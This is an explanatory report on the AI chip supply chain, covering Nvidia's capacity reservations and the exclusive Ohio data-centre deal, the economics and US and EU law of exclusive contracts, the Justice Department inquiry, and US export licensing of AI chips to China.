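| Nvidia and KYEC, October 2026 | Chip testing capacity, for $1.1 billion | Signed | Tom's Hardware |
| Nvidia with SPIL and Kinsus, November 2026 | Packaging and substrate capacity set aside for Nvidia | Signed | Supply Chain Market |
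| Nvidia and SK Group, July 2026 | Long-term memory supply and joint development | Letters of intent | Nvidia |
| OpenAI with Samsung and SK Hynix, October 2025 | Target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month | Letters of intent | OpenAI |
| Nvidia and TSMC | Over half of CoWoS capacity | Reported | Trade press |
| Samsung and several customers | About 70% of memory capacity through 2031 | Reported | TrendForce |
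| Google and Intel | Packaging for over three million TPUs in 2028 | Reported | Tom's Hardware |

### What is left for other buyers

Suppose a packaging company can produce 100 units a year. One chip designer reserves 55 of them and two others reserve 15 each, leaving 15 for everyone else. The table shows how that remainder changes.

| Situation | Largest buyer | Next two together | Everyone else |
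|---|---|---|---|
| Output as planned (100) | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Output 10% below plan, reserved orders first (90) | 55 | 30 | 5 |
| Largest buyer takes 10% less than it reserved (100) | 49.5 | 30 | 20.5 |
| 50 new units, shared as before (150) | 82.5 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 50 new units, all paid for and reserved by the largest buyer (150) | 105 | 30 | 15 |

Buyers without a reservation bear the full effect of unexpected changes in production or in other buyers' orders. A 10% shortfall in production reduces their supply by two thirds, while a 10% cut in the largest buyer's orders increases it by over a third. This would make it very hard for a startup with a good chip design to plan production, even in a year when it got enough supply.

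The last row most closely resembles Nvidia's deals with Amkor, SPIL and Kinsus. Nobody gets fewer units than before, and the industry can make more chips, but everyone else's share falls from 15% to 10% as the market grows by half. Whether the deal leaves rivals worse off depends on what the supplier would otherwise have built with other customers' money. Rivals lose nothing if the supplier could not have financed the expansion without the deal, but they lose capacity they could have had if the supplier had only enough machines and engineers for one expansion and gave it to Nvidia.

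In practice, the remainder may be even smaller than in this example. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, companies other than the four biggest chip designers got less than 10% of CoWoS and HBM. The remainder is also expensive. A 36-gigabyte stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, reportedly costs $2,100 on the open market, four to five times the price under long-term agreements.

Nvidia also seems to get better terms than other large customers that have contracts. SemiAnalysis estimates that in 2027 SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit of HBM4, and AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google $3.70 to $4.10. For a 36-gigabyte stack, that is about $860 to $950 for Nvidia and $1,070 to $1,180 for the others, nearly a quarter more. The gap matters because HBM is a large part of a chip's production cost, but Nvidia's profit margins are so high that its competitors could easily pay more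 for memory and still charge less for the chip.

Tom's Hardware seems to overstate the effect on Nvidia's biggest rivals when it describes Nvidia's purchasing as a strategy that effectively denies rivals access to enough capacity. In May 2026, AMD announced over $10 billion of investment in Taiwan's chip industry, aimed particularly at packaging, and it plans to spend more. Google has reportedly reserved capacity at Intel. Companies of this size respond to a reservation by reserving capacity themselves, which leaves even less for smaller buyers. Whether Nvidia's reservations break competition law is a separate question that requires evidence of their effect on competitors.

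### An exclusive customer in Ohio

Nvidia has also obtained exclusivity at the other end of the supply chain, where sites with enough electricity are scarce. In August 2026 it signed guarantees for a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing. OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity there for 20 years, and the site will host only Nvidia equipment, "subject to limited exceptions". Nvidia does not list them in its summary of the deal.

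If OpenAI fails to pay its rent, Nvidia has to cover it, up to $105 billion. The obligation begins for each of the nine buildings when that building is ready, and it shrinks as OpenAI pays. The first building is expected in fiscal 2029. Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by November, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts on similar terms.

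A 20-year lease will outlast several generations of chips. The clause therefore covers equipment that Nvidia has not yet designed, and it excludes competitors' future chips, however good, unless an exception applies. Competitors can still sell to OpenAI for its other sites, where OpenAI can also install its own chips.

Nvidia estimates that filling the campus once would take about 1.5 million GPUs and bring it $150 billion to $200 billion. At its current margins, the gross profit from those sales would exceed the maximum guarantee. The guarantee is riskier than this comparison suggests, because if OpenAI could not pay its rent, it would not be buying the next generation of GPUs either. Nvidia would also have to look for a new tenant when other AI companies might be short of money. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, reportedly halved the company's initial commitment to the project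 before it signed.

### How much memory makers can charge

Large contracts make Nvidia dependent on its suppliers too. Kress told investors in August 2026 that the company faced "extreme pricing conditions in memory", that prices had risen more than it expected, and that they would rise further in 2027. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of what it sells, was 74.8% in the quarter to October, and the company expects 71% to 72% in the next quarter. On quarterly revenue of $130 billion, that drop would reduce its gross profit by between $3.6 billion and $4.9 billion.

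Nvidia is also paying more for other components and manufacturing while honouring prices already agreed with its customers, so memory isn't the only cause of the fall. Still, the fall shows a limit to what long-term contracts achieve. If Nvidia had fixed its memory prices at the old level for several years, the increases would not have hurt it this much, so its agreements probably guarantee quantities more firmly than prices.

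Nvidia can't credibly threaten to leave SK Hynix, either. All three big HBM makers have other customers waiting, so a chip designer that left SK Hynix would have to ask Samsung or Micron for stacks they had largely promised to others. Export limits on memory do little to change this.

Memory makers still have reasons to sign long contracts. Samsung sells most of its output for at most a quarter of the open-market price of $2,100, but few stacks sell at that price, and it would fall quickly if Samsung offered all its output on the open market. Memory companies have also lived through several gluts, and a contract to 2031 gives them steadier income when they decide to build a factory, though they miss some of the profit while supply is short. SK Hynix may have another reason. SemiAnalysis believes that Nvidia informally gives SK Group preferential access to its GPUs, which are also scarce,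 in exchange for cheaper memory.

Nvidia plans to pass part of the increase on to customers by raising its own prices at the start of fiscal 2028. It expects its margin to recover only slightly, to 72% or 73%. Cloud companies and AI developers will then pay much of the cost of the memory shortage, plus Nvidia's margin.

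## When exclusive contracts shut rivals out, and what ends them

Nvidia's suppliers and customers signed their contracts voluntarily. This is puzzling if the contracts keep rivals out, because both groups usually do better when several firms compete for their business. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone would knowingly help a dominant firm exclude its competitors, and the legal tests draw on both sides.

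### Why a buyer should refuse

Aaron Director and Edward Levi, at the University of Chicago, argued in 1956 that a buyer would refuse to sign an exclusive contract that kept a new seller out of a monopolist's market. Suppose competition would make the buyer better off by 50, but the monopolist would gain only 40 from that buyer by keeping the newcomer out. Nobody gets the other 10, because at the monopoly price the buyer goes without some units that were worth more to it than they cost to make. The buyer would want at least 50 to sign, and the monopolist would pay at most 40.

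Richard Posner and Robert Bork used this argument in the 1970s against a ruling on the United Shoe Machinery Corporation. According to Bolton (1986), in *The Role of Contracts in Industrial Organisation Theory*, the company controlled 85% of its market and leased machines to shoemakers on terms that seemed to make it hard for other manufacturers to compete. A judge found the leases illegal. Posner objected that shoemakers were unlikely to strengthen a monopoly over themselves without compensation. Bork concluded that exclusive contracts must have some purpose other than shutting out rivals.

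### How a few signatures can be enough

The Chicago argument is about one buyer at a time. But Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) pointed out in *Naked Exclusion* that a newcomer often needs several customers to cover its costs, so a buyer who signs an exclusive contract also affects the other buyers.

Suppose there are three buyers with the numbers above, and a newcomer needs two of them to enter. If the incumbent pays one buyer 50 to sign, the newcomer can still sell to the other two and enters, so the incumbent has paid 50 to gain 40. If the incumbent pays two buyers a total of 100, the newcomer stays out, and the incumbent can charge all three the monopoly price and gain 120. The scheme is profitable because the third buyer loses 50 without compensation.

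| Free buyers the newcomer needs | Buyers the incumbent must sign | Cost | Gain | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 150 | 120 | −30 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 120 | 70 |

The incumbent may not even have to pay buyers to sign. If each buyer expects the other two to sign, it also expects the newcomer to stay out regardless of its own choice, so it loses nothing by signing. The opposite belief is also self-fulfilling, because nobody signs if everybody expects the others to refuse. In a 2000 comment on the paper, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed that exclusion doesn't depend on such beliefs if the incumbent can make different offers to different buyers, as it does when it pays two of the three.

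The incumbent can also approach buyers one after another. In an example by Rasmusen and his co-authors, it needs signatures from 90 of 100 customers, each of whom would lose 14 if no rival entered, and it gains 10 from each. Paying all 90 would cost 1,260 for a gain of 1,000. But once 70 have signed, the incumbent would pay 20 of the remaining 30, because that costs 280 and the 30 together bring in 300. The next ten customers can foresee that refusing would change nothing, so they sign for free. The earlier customers can reason the same way, so the incumbent pays nobody.

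Buyers can defeat these schemes if they act together. In the three-buyer case, the incumbent cannot offer two buyers more than 60 each on average, so the third could pay one of them 11 to refuse and still be 39 better off. But competing companies seldom make such arrangements, partly because discussing their purchases may break competition law.

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Exclusion was less likely if the buyers could communicate and the seller had to make them all the same offer. A seller that could make different offers used them to divide the buyers, which made exclusion more likely even when the buyers could communicate.

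These models fit the largest AI chip buyers poorly. Google supported its TPUs largely from its own demand. If a newcomer needs only one customer of that size, the incumbent has to sign all of them to shut it out, which loses money in the example. Smaller cloud companies are closer to the buyers in the models. None could support a new chip alone, and some need Nvidia's financial backing to buy its equipment.

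The theory also applies to suppliers. A small chip designer needs only one of the three HBM makers to be free to supply it, so Nvidia would have to sign exclusive contracts with all three to shut it out. Each maker would want compensation for losing customers who, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, will pay nearly a quarter more than Nvidia does.

### Penalties for leaving

Many contracts let a buyer leave if it pays damages. In 1987 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed that an incumbent and a buyer can use those damages to take money from a newcomer. *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism* (Landeo and Spier, 2015) turned the theory into an experiment. The product costs the incumbent 1,300 to make. It costs the newcomer 100 with a probability of three quarters and 600 otherwise, and the incumbent may have to write the contract without knowing which. With no contract, the newcomer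 would win the sale at a price of 1,300.

Suppose the incumbent offers a price of 1,300 and damages of 1,000. The buyer will now switch only if the newcomer charges 300 or less. A newcomer with costs of 100 can do that, and the incumbent then collects the damages, but a newcomer with costs of 600 cannot. The incumbent earns 750 on average, compared with 500 if it sets damages at 500 and lets in both kinds of newcomer. It therefore chooses the higher damages, and a quarter of the time it sells a product for 1,300 that a newcomer could have made for 600.

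The buyer has little reason to refuse, since it would have paid 1,300 without the contract too. The newcomer, which had no part in the negotiation, bears the cost.

Bolton's thesis, which includes an early version of this theory, describes the damages a buyer owes for leaving a contract as an entry fee for the newcomer. In its simplest case, the incumbent's best contract halves the chance of entry. The thesis also distinguishes a contract's nominal length from its effective length. A 20-year contract hardly binds a buyer who can leave without paying damages, but high damages bind a buyer even if the newcomer is much better.

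A take-or-pay clause works like a very high penalty for switching suppliers. If a cloud company must pay for $1 billion of chips whether or not it takes them, and cannot resell them, a competitor with equally good chips would have to give its own away to replace that order.

The theory is weakened by the possibility that the incumbent will agree to lower the damages once a much cheaper newcomer appears, because otherwise it collects nothing. In the experiment, sellers proposed the lowest damages more often when the parties could renegotiate, as Landeo and Spier had predicted, but the sellers still captured some of the newcomer's profit. Without renegotiation, most sellers asked for less than the theory predicts, apparently because they expected buyers to reject unfair terms. Large companies with lawyers may be less sensitive to fairness. Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017), in *Contracts as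 a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, found that when no single buyer affects whether the newcomer enters, an incumbent can use such damages to keep out even a far more efficient competitor.

### Does exclusivity get factories built?

The usual defence of exclusive contracts is that they protect investment. If Nvidia pays for a packaging line and AMD then reserves the line's output, Nvidia has subsidised a competitor and may decide not to pay for the next line.

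Economists disagree about how far this defence goes. Segal and Whinston (2000), in *Exclusive Contracts and Protection of Investments*, found that exclusivity affects an investment only when the investment changes the value of trading with others. De Meza and Selvaggi (2007), in *Exclusive contracts foster relationship-specific investment*, made different assumptions about bargaining and concluded that exclusivity can also encourage investments useful only to the two parties to the contract, particularly when it secures an essential input. A packaging line can serve many chip designers after some adaptation, so exclusivity could affect investment in one under either theory.

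But more investment can also make harmful exclusion worthwhile for a buyer and its supplier, according to *Exclusive dealing* (Fumagalli, Motta and Rønde, 2007). Suppose that trade between the two is worth 100, and that the buyer's trade with a newcomer would be worth 140, of which the newcomer would keep 30. The buyer and supplier would share 110 if they let the newcomer in, which is more than 100, so they don't sign an exclusive contract. Now suppose that exclusivity would lead the supplier to make a cheap improvement worth 20. They would then have 120 to share, which is more than 110, so they sign, even though trade with the newcomer would have been worth 140 in total.

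An investor also seldom needs full exclusivity. A reservation for a few years gives Nvidia the output it paid for and leaves the factory free to sell the rest. If Nvidia insisted on barring the factory from selling AMD capacity that Nvidia didn't want, the investment defence would be much less convincing.

### The legal tests

US law has no general ban on exclusive contracts. Section 3 of the Clayton Act, printed in the U.S. Code as *Sale, etc., on agreement not to use goods of competitor* (2024), makes it illegal to sell goods or give a discount on the condition that the customer doesn't use a competitor's goods, if doing so may substantially lessen competition. Section 3 covers conditions that sellers impose on customers, so the Sherman Act would apply instead if a chip designer barred a memory maker from serving the designer's rivals. Section 1 of that act covers agreements that restrain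 trade, and section 2 covers monopolisation. Under section 2, having a monopoly is legal, but gaining or keeping one by excluding competitors rather than by offering a better product is illegal.

In *Tampa Electric Co. v. Nashville Coal Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an exclusive contract violates section 3 of the Clayton Act only if it closes a substantial share of the relevant market to competitors. A Florida power company had agreed to buy all the coal for one plant from a single supplier for 20 years. The Court counted about 700 other producers who could have competed for the business, found that the contract covered less than 1% of the market, and upheld it. It also held that a contract that passes this test does not violate the Sherman Act either. Courts have since rarely condemned exclusive deals that cover less than 30% to 40% of a market.

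OpenAI's lease in Ohio also lasts 20 years. If Nvidia took four years to fill the campus with equipment, its annual sales there would be 5% to 7% of the revenue its forecasts imply for fiscal 2028. On its own, the Ohio clause would probably pass the Tampa Electric test. Nvidia has also reportedly reserved over half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, a large enough share to concern a court. But a reservation doesn't forbid TSMC from serving others, and Nvidia seems to use what it reserves.

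The European Union used to be stricter about exclusive contracts by dominant firms, and in 2007 Fumagalli and her co-authors described its treatment of them as an automatic ban in practice. In 2009, the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, mainly for rebates to computer makers that bought all or nearly all of their processors from Intel. But in 2017 the EU's highest court told the lower court to examine whether the rebates could have excluded a competitor as efficient as Intel. The lower court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission had not proved that they could, and the highest court agreed in 2024. By then the Commission had imposed a smaller fine for payments Intel made to computer makers to delay or restrict products with AMD chips.

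To illustrate the rebate test, suppose a computer maker needs 100 processors, which Intel sells for €100 each, and must buy 70 of them from Intel because its own customers want Intel's. Intel offers 10% off all 100 if the computer maker buys the other 30 from Intel too. All 100 would then cost €9,000, and the 70 alone would cost €7,000 at full price. To match the offer, AMD has to sell its 30 for €2,000, or about €67 each. If Intel's own cost per processor is above €67, an equally efficient competitor would lose money by matching it.

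### The US inquiry into Nvidia

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's conduct since 2024 but has not found that the company broke the law or sued it. The investigation was still going on in November 2026, according to NDTV Profit.

Early reports concerned customers' freedom to switch suppliers. *Here's why Nvidia's aggressive sales tactics are in the DOJ's crosshairs* (Daniel, 2024) reports that officials worried Nvidia penalised companies that did not use its AI chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever works best.

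More recently, officials have looked into whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip startup. NDTV reported this in October 2026, citing unnamed people. The officials have also asked how Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would affect competition.

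If the allegation about allocations is true, the conduct would resemble tying, in which a firm uses its power over one product to sell another. Tying can be illegal if it excludes competitors. In *International Business Machines Corp. v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court applied section 3 of the Clayton Act to IBM, which leased its machines on the condition that customers used IBM's punch cards in them.

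While GPUs are scarce, an extra allocation of them can be harder to match than a discount. A rival maker of network switches has no GPUs to offer, so to match the offer it would have to cut its price by whatever the customer could have earned with the extra chips, which may be more than the switches cost.

Nvidia has some plausible defenses. A customer that buys chips and networking gear together may be able to use them sooner, which is a sensible reason to serve it first. Scott Bickley, an analyst Daniel interviewed, said that chipmakers have always allocated supply and that Nvidia's biggest customers were free to use their own equipment. Jim Keller, who runs a competing chip company, said customers felt pressured to buy Nvidia's networking gear, but he did not think the tactics were illegal.

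Daniel expected that the department would have to prove tying through formal contracts, not just pressure. That may overstate the difficulty, because section 3 also covers an "understanding". The department would still need to show that the practice closed a substantial share of the networking market to rivals, and nobody has published a figure for that share.

The Groq deal raises a question about merger review. Groq designs chips for running trained AI models. In December 2025 it gave Nvidia a "nonexclusive" licence to its technology, and its chief executive and chief operating officer moved to Nvidia, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. CNA's *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* gives the price as $17 billion, and International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4% As DOJ Probes Whether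 $20B Groq Deal Dodges* gives it as $20 billion. Either price is far above the value at which an ordinary acquisition automatically requires government review.

The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid that review, and has sent the company a formal demand for information. The department could fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. Nvidia says the deal rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers. Groq still sells cloud computing, and because the licence is nonexclusive, it can presumably license its technology to others. But Groq's founder and other executives now work for Nvidia, and without them a competitor might find the chip designs much less useful.

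Such cases take years. Bickley expected any fine to be "basically pocket change" compared with what Nvidia would have earned by the time the investigation ended.

### What ends a contract's hold

Most of Nvidia's supply commitments expire fairly soon. Only about 7% of what it had promised by late October 2026 falls due after January 2029. Nvidia will have to keep signing new contracts to maintain its priority with suppliers.

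Expiry helps a newcomer less if the contracts end at different times. Suppose the three buyers in the earlier example each sign for three years, and one contract ends each year. The newcomer needs two free buyers, but only one is free at a time. It can still enter if it can afford to serve one buyer at a loss until the next contract ends.

Suppliers also have reasons to keep several customers. A memory maker that sold only to Nvidia would suffer badly if Nvidia cancelled orders, and it could not use another buyer's offer to negotiate a better price. Samsung has reportedly spread its long-term agreements across several large customers.

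New capacity makes reservations less valuable, because once a factory has idle machines, a buyer without a reservation can place an order. Much of the new memory and substrate capacity is due in 2028, though buyers who paid in advance get the first claim on it.

Buyers can hasten this by qualifying a second source, another supplier of the same part. IBM wanted a second manufacturer for the Intel processor in its first personal computer, and Intel licensed the design to AMD, which later became its main competitor in processors. In AI chips, Samsung more than doubled its share of HBM revenue in a year, which suggests that memory buyers can shift fairly quickly once a supplier's product passes their tests. Changing foundries takes longer because each has its own manufacturing rules, so the designer must redo much of the layout. Intel's EMIB-T may give designers a second source for packaging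 in 2027.

The largest buyers have gone further and designed their own chips. Google now sells TPU systems as well as renting them out. According to Observer, these sales contributed to the 103% growth in Google Cloud's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon said in October 2025 that nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in a cluster for the AI developer Anthropic, and that Anthropic would be using more than a million by the end of that year.

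AMD sells its GPUs to companies that don't design their own. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of them, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, at almost no cost if the project meets its targets. AMD is a challenger using shares to attract a customer, whereas Posner had expected an incumbent to compensate its customers for staying.

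These alternatives have not yet reduced Nvidia's sales. Its data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Customers renewing multi-year rentals of its older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Demand is strong enough for several chip designers to grow quickly at once. Lior Prosor, an investor Observer interviewed, thinks Nvidia may lose some of the market for inference, the work of running trained models.

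A buyer that designs its own chip needs Nvidia less, but it still depends on Nvidia's suppliers for memory and packaging. To replace a million GPUs with TPUs in 2027, Google would have to find both in a year for which Nvidia has already placed very large orders.

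## How export licensing decides who may buy AI chips

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, even if they have secured the memory and packaging to make them. A buyer there cannot avoid this requirement by paying more or ordering earlier. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on applications. People often compare the rules to the US tax code because they are so complex and change so often, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to*.

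### What an exporter has to check

Suppose a distributor in California wants to sell 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are from the Hopper generation, two generations before Vera Rubin. The distributor first has to classify them. On the US control list, AI chips above certain performance limits are classified as 3A090, and computers that contain them as 4A090. The H200 chips are well above the limits, so they are classified as 3A090.

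The distributor then looks at the destination. Until November 2026, chips like this needed a licence to be exported to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). These include countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, and others from which BIS fears chips might be passed on. BIS has since added five more, including Singapore and Malaysia.

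Ownership matters as well as location. If the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, the distributor needs a licence even if the customer is in Germany. This headquarters test dates from November 2023. Exporters later became unsure whether it still applied, and BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did.

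The distributor also has to check everyone involved in the sale against the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company almost anything that US export rules cover, including goods that other companies in the same country can buy without one, and BIS usually refuses to grant it. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*. Separate rules restrict sales for military uses, for weapons and for some supercomputers, whoever the buyer is.

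If the sale needs a licence and no exception applies, the distributor submits an application that names the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Its decision depends heavily on the review policy for that type of sale. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve the sale. Under case-by-case review, it starts with neither presumption.

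| Customer for a chip sent from the United States, from January 2026 | H200 | Blackwell B200 |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | No licence needed until November 2026 | No licence needed until November 2026 |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese company in China | Case by case | Presumption of denial |
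| Company on the Entity List | Usually refused | Usually refused |

A Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in China than for one in Singapore. BIS relaxed its licensing policy in January 2026, but only for users located in China or Macau.

### How US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and could send them to a Chinese customer without their entering the United States. A country's export rules would not normally apply to such a shipment, but the foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to some goods made abroad. It covers goods that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, and goods made in a factory that uses major equipment that is itself such a product.

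TSMC's factories meet this condition because they use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The rule then covers a chip if it exceeds the performance limits and is going to one of the listed countries, or to a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. TSMC therefore needs a BIS licence to send an H200 from Taiwan to Shenzhen.

The rule also applies if no American company designed the chip. If a Chinese startup designed a powerful AI chip and hired TSMC to make it, TSMC would need a licence to deliver the finished product. BIS first showed how effective this could be in 2020, when it applied a version of the rule to chips made for Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

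Foreign manufacturers comply largely because they need to keep buying American machines, spare parts and software. But a manufacturer can only comply if it knows what a chip can do and who will receive it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a model certificate that a supplier can use to tell the next company in the chain whether the rule covers its product. BIS's October 2023 rule also added five warning signs that companies should look for (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

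### Scoring a chip

BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can usually process twice as many if they are half as long. Multiplying by the bit length therefore prevents a chip from getting a higher score just because its maker quotes the speed for shorter numbers. The calculation uses the chip's peak speed and counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. If the score differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

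An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying that by the bit length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The chip performs 16-bit operations half as fast, so its TPP is the same for those.

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid, because a designer could sell four small chips instead of one large one. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 / 814, or 19.4. A chip with a quarter of the H100's TPP and a quarter of its die area would have the same density.

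| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 |
| H100, H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| Blackwell B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 |

The H200 has the same TPP score as the H100 because Nvidia used the same processor and gave it larger, faster memory, which TPP does not measure. TPP also does not measure how quickly chips exchange data, which matters when thousands of them train a model together.

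### Chips designed to fall below the limits

In October 2022, BIS restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. It later modified the H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

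The slower connections made these chips less useful for training large models, though engineers could make up part of the difference with better software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition about connections and introduced performance density. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more, which covered both the A800 and the H800. Chips with lower scores also needed one in any of these cases:

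- The TPP was at least 2,400 and the density at least 1.6.
- The TPP was at least 1,600 and the density at least 3.2.

One rule allowed BIS to let exporters ship some of the less powerful chips after notifying it in advance. The rule also extended the controls to more countries, including several in the Middle East, and introduced the headquarters test. BIS set a presumption of denial for China and other arms-embargoed countries, and a presumption of approval for most of the newly added countries.

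Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP of 2,368 was about 1% below the limit of 2,400, and its performance density of 2.9 was below the threshold of 3.2. Nvidia used the same large die as in the H100 but turned off much of it, which made the H20 expensive to produce for its processing power. The H20 had 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory was faster.

Fast memory is especially valuable for running a trained model. To generate each word or fragment of a word, the chip must read the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 can answer a single user about a fifth faster. The H100 is far better for training, and it also does better when serving many users at once, because the chip then performs more calculations each time it reads the weights.

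Companies had asked for clear limits. In comments on the 2022 rule, some complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and one said simpler controls would work better. BIS simplified the calculation in 2023. But with any clear limit, chip designers also know what to stay under, and a company like Nvidia can produce a new version of a chip faster than BIS has usually updated its rules.

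BIS also has reasons not to warn companies of changes. It rejected a longer delay before the 2022 rule took effect because Chinese buyers could have used six months to stockpile equipment and components.

### The policy changes of 2025

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States' 18 closest partners would face few limits, and arms-embargoed countries would remain under a presumption of denial. Most other countries would each have a quota of about 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, equal to some 50,000 H100s, although approved data-centre operators could import more. A limit on a country's total TPP is harder to design around than a limit on each chip, because weaker chips use less of the quota but also provide less computing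 power.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, when BIS issued a new one on rented computing and shipments through Southeast Asia. In the meantime, exporters had to work with a regulation that was still legally in place but mostly not in use. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule, and that BIS had to submit it to Congress before it could formally take effect (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The decision probably made little practical difference, because the office could not force BIS to enforce anything.

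In April 2025, BIS restricted the H20 by sending Nvidia a letter rather than changing the published limits. Chipmakers find it much harder to design around such a letter than around a numerical limit. It is also harder to plan for, which is why Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge.

The administration reversed this decision in July and began issuing H20 licences. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. Later that month, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put this into effect (Fortune, 2025). By late October, Nvidia had made only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library. A 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

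### The rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS carried this out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Exporting the H200 to China still requires a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

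BIS seems to have chosen these limits to fit existing products. AMD's MI325X, which the rule gives as an example alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The B200 is far above both limits.

The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot qualify by designing a new chip to fit the limits. The B200, for example, has two large dies. A new version with only one would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes a second, which is within the limits, but the policy would not cover it. This makes the policy much harder to get around with special versions than the rules of 2022 and 2023.

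The exporter also has to meet several other conditions:

- Exports of a chip to China and Macau can be at most 50% of what the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS measures this by total TPP, from when the chip first went on sale there until the date of the application.
- Exports must not delay any existing or new US order for the exporter's advanced chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
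- An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the performance of every shipment, though it can test a sample instead of every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale.
- The buyer must have procedures to keep military users and companies on the Entity List from using the chips, including over a network. The exporter has to list the buyer's intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other places.
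- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

The 50% cap limits a chip's exports to China to half the total shipped to American customers, so older chips usually have a larger allowance. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to American customers, it could export 1 million to China, even if Americans had since stopped buying them. A new chip would have almost no allowance at first.

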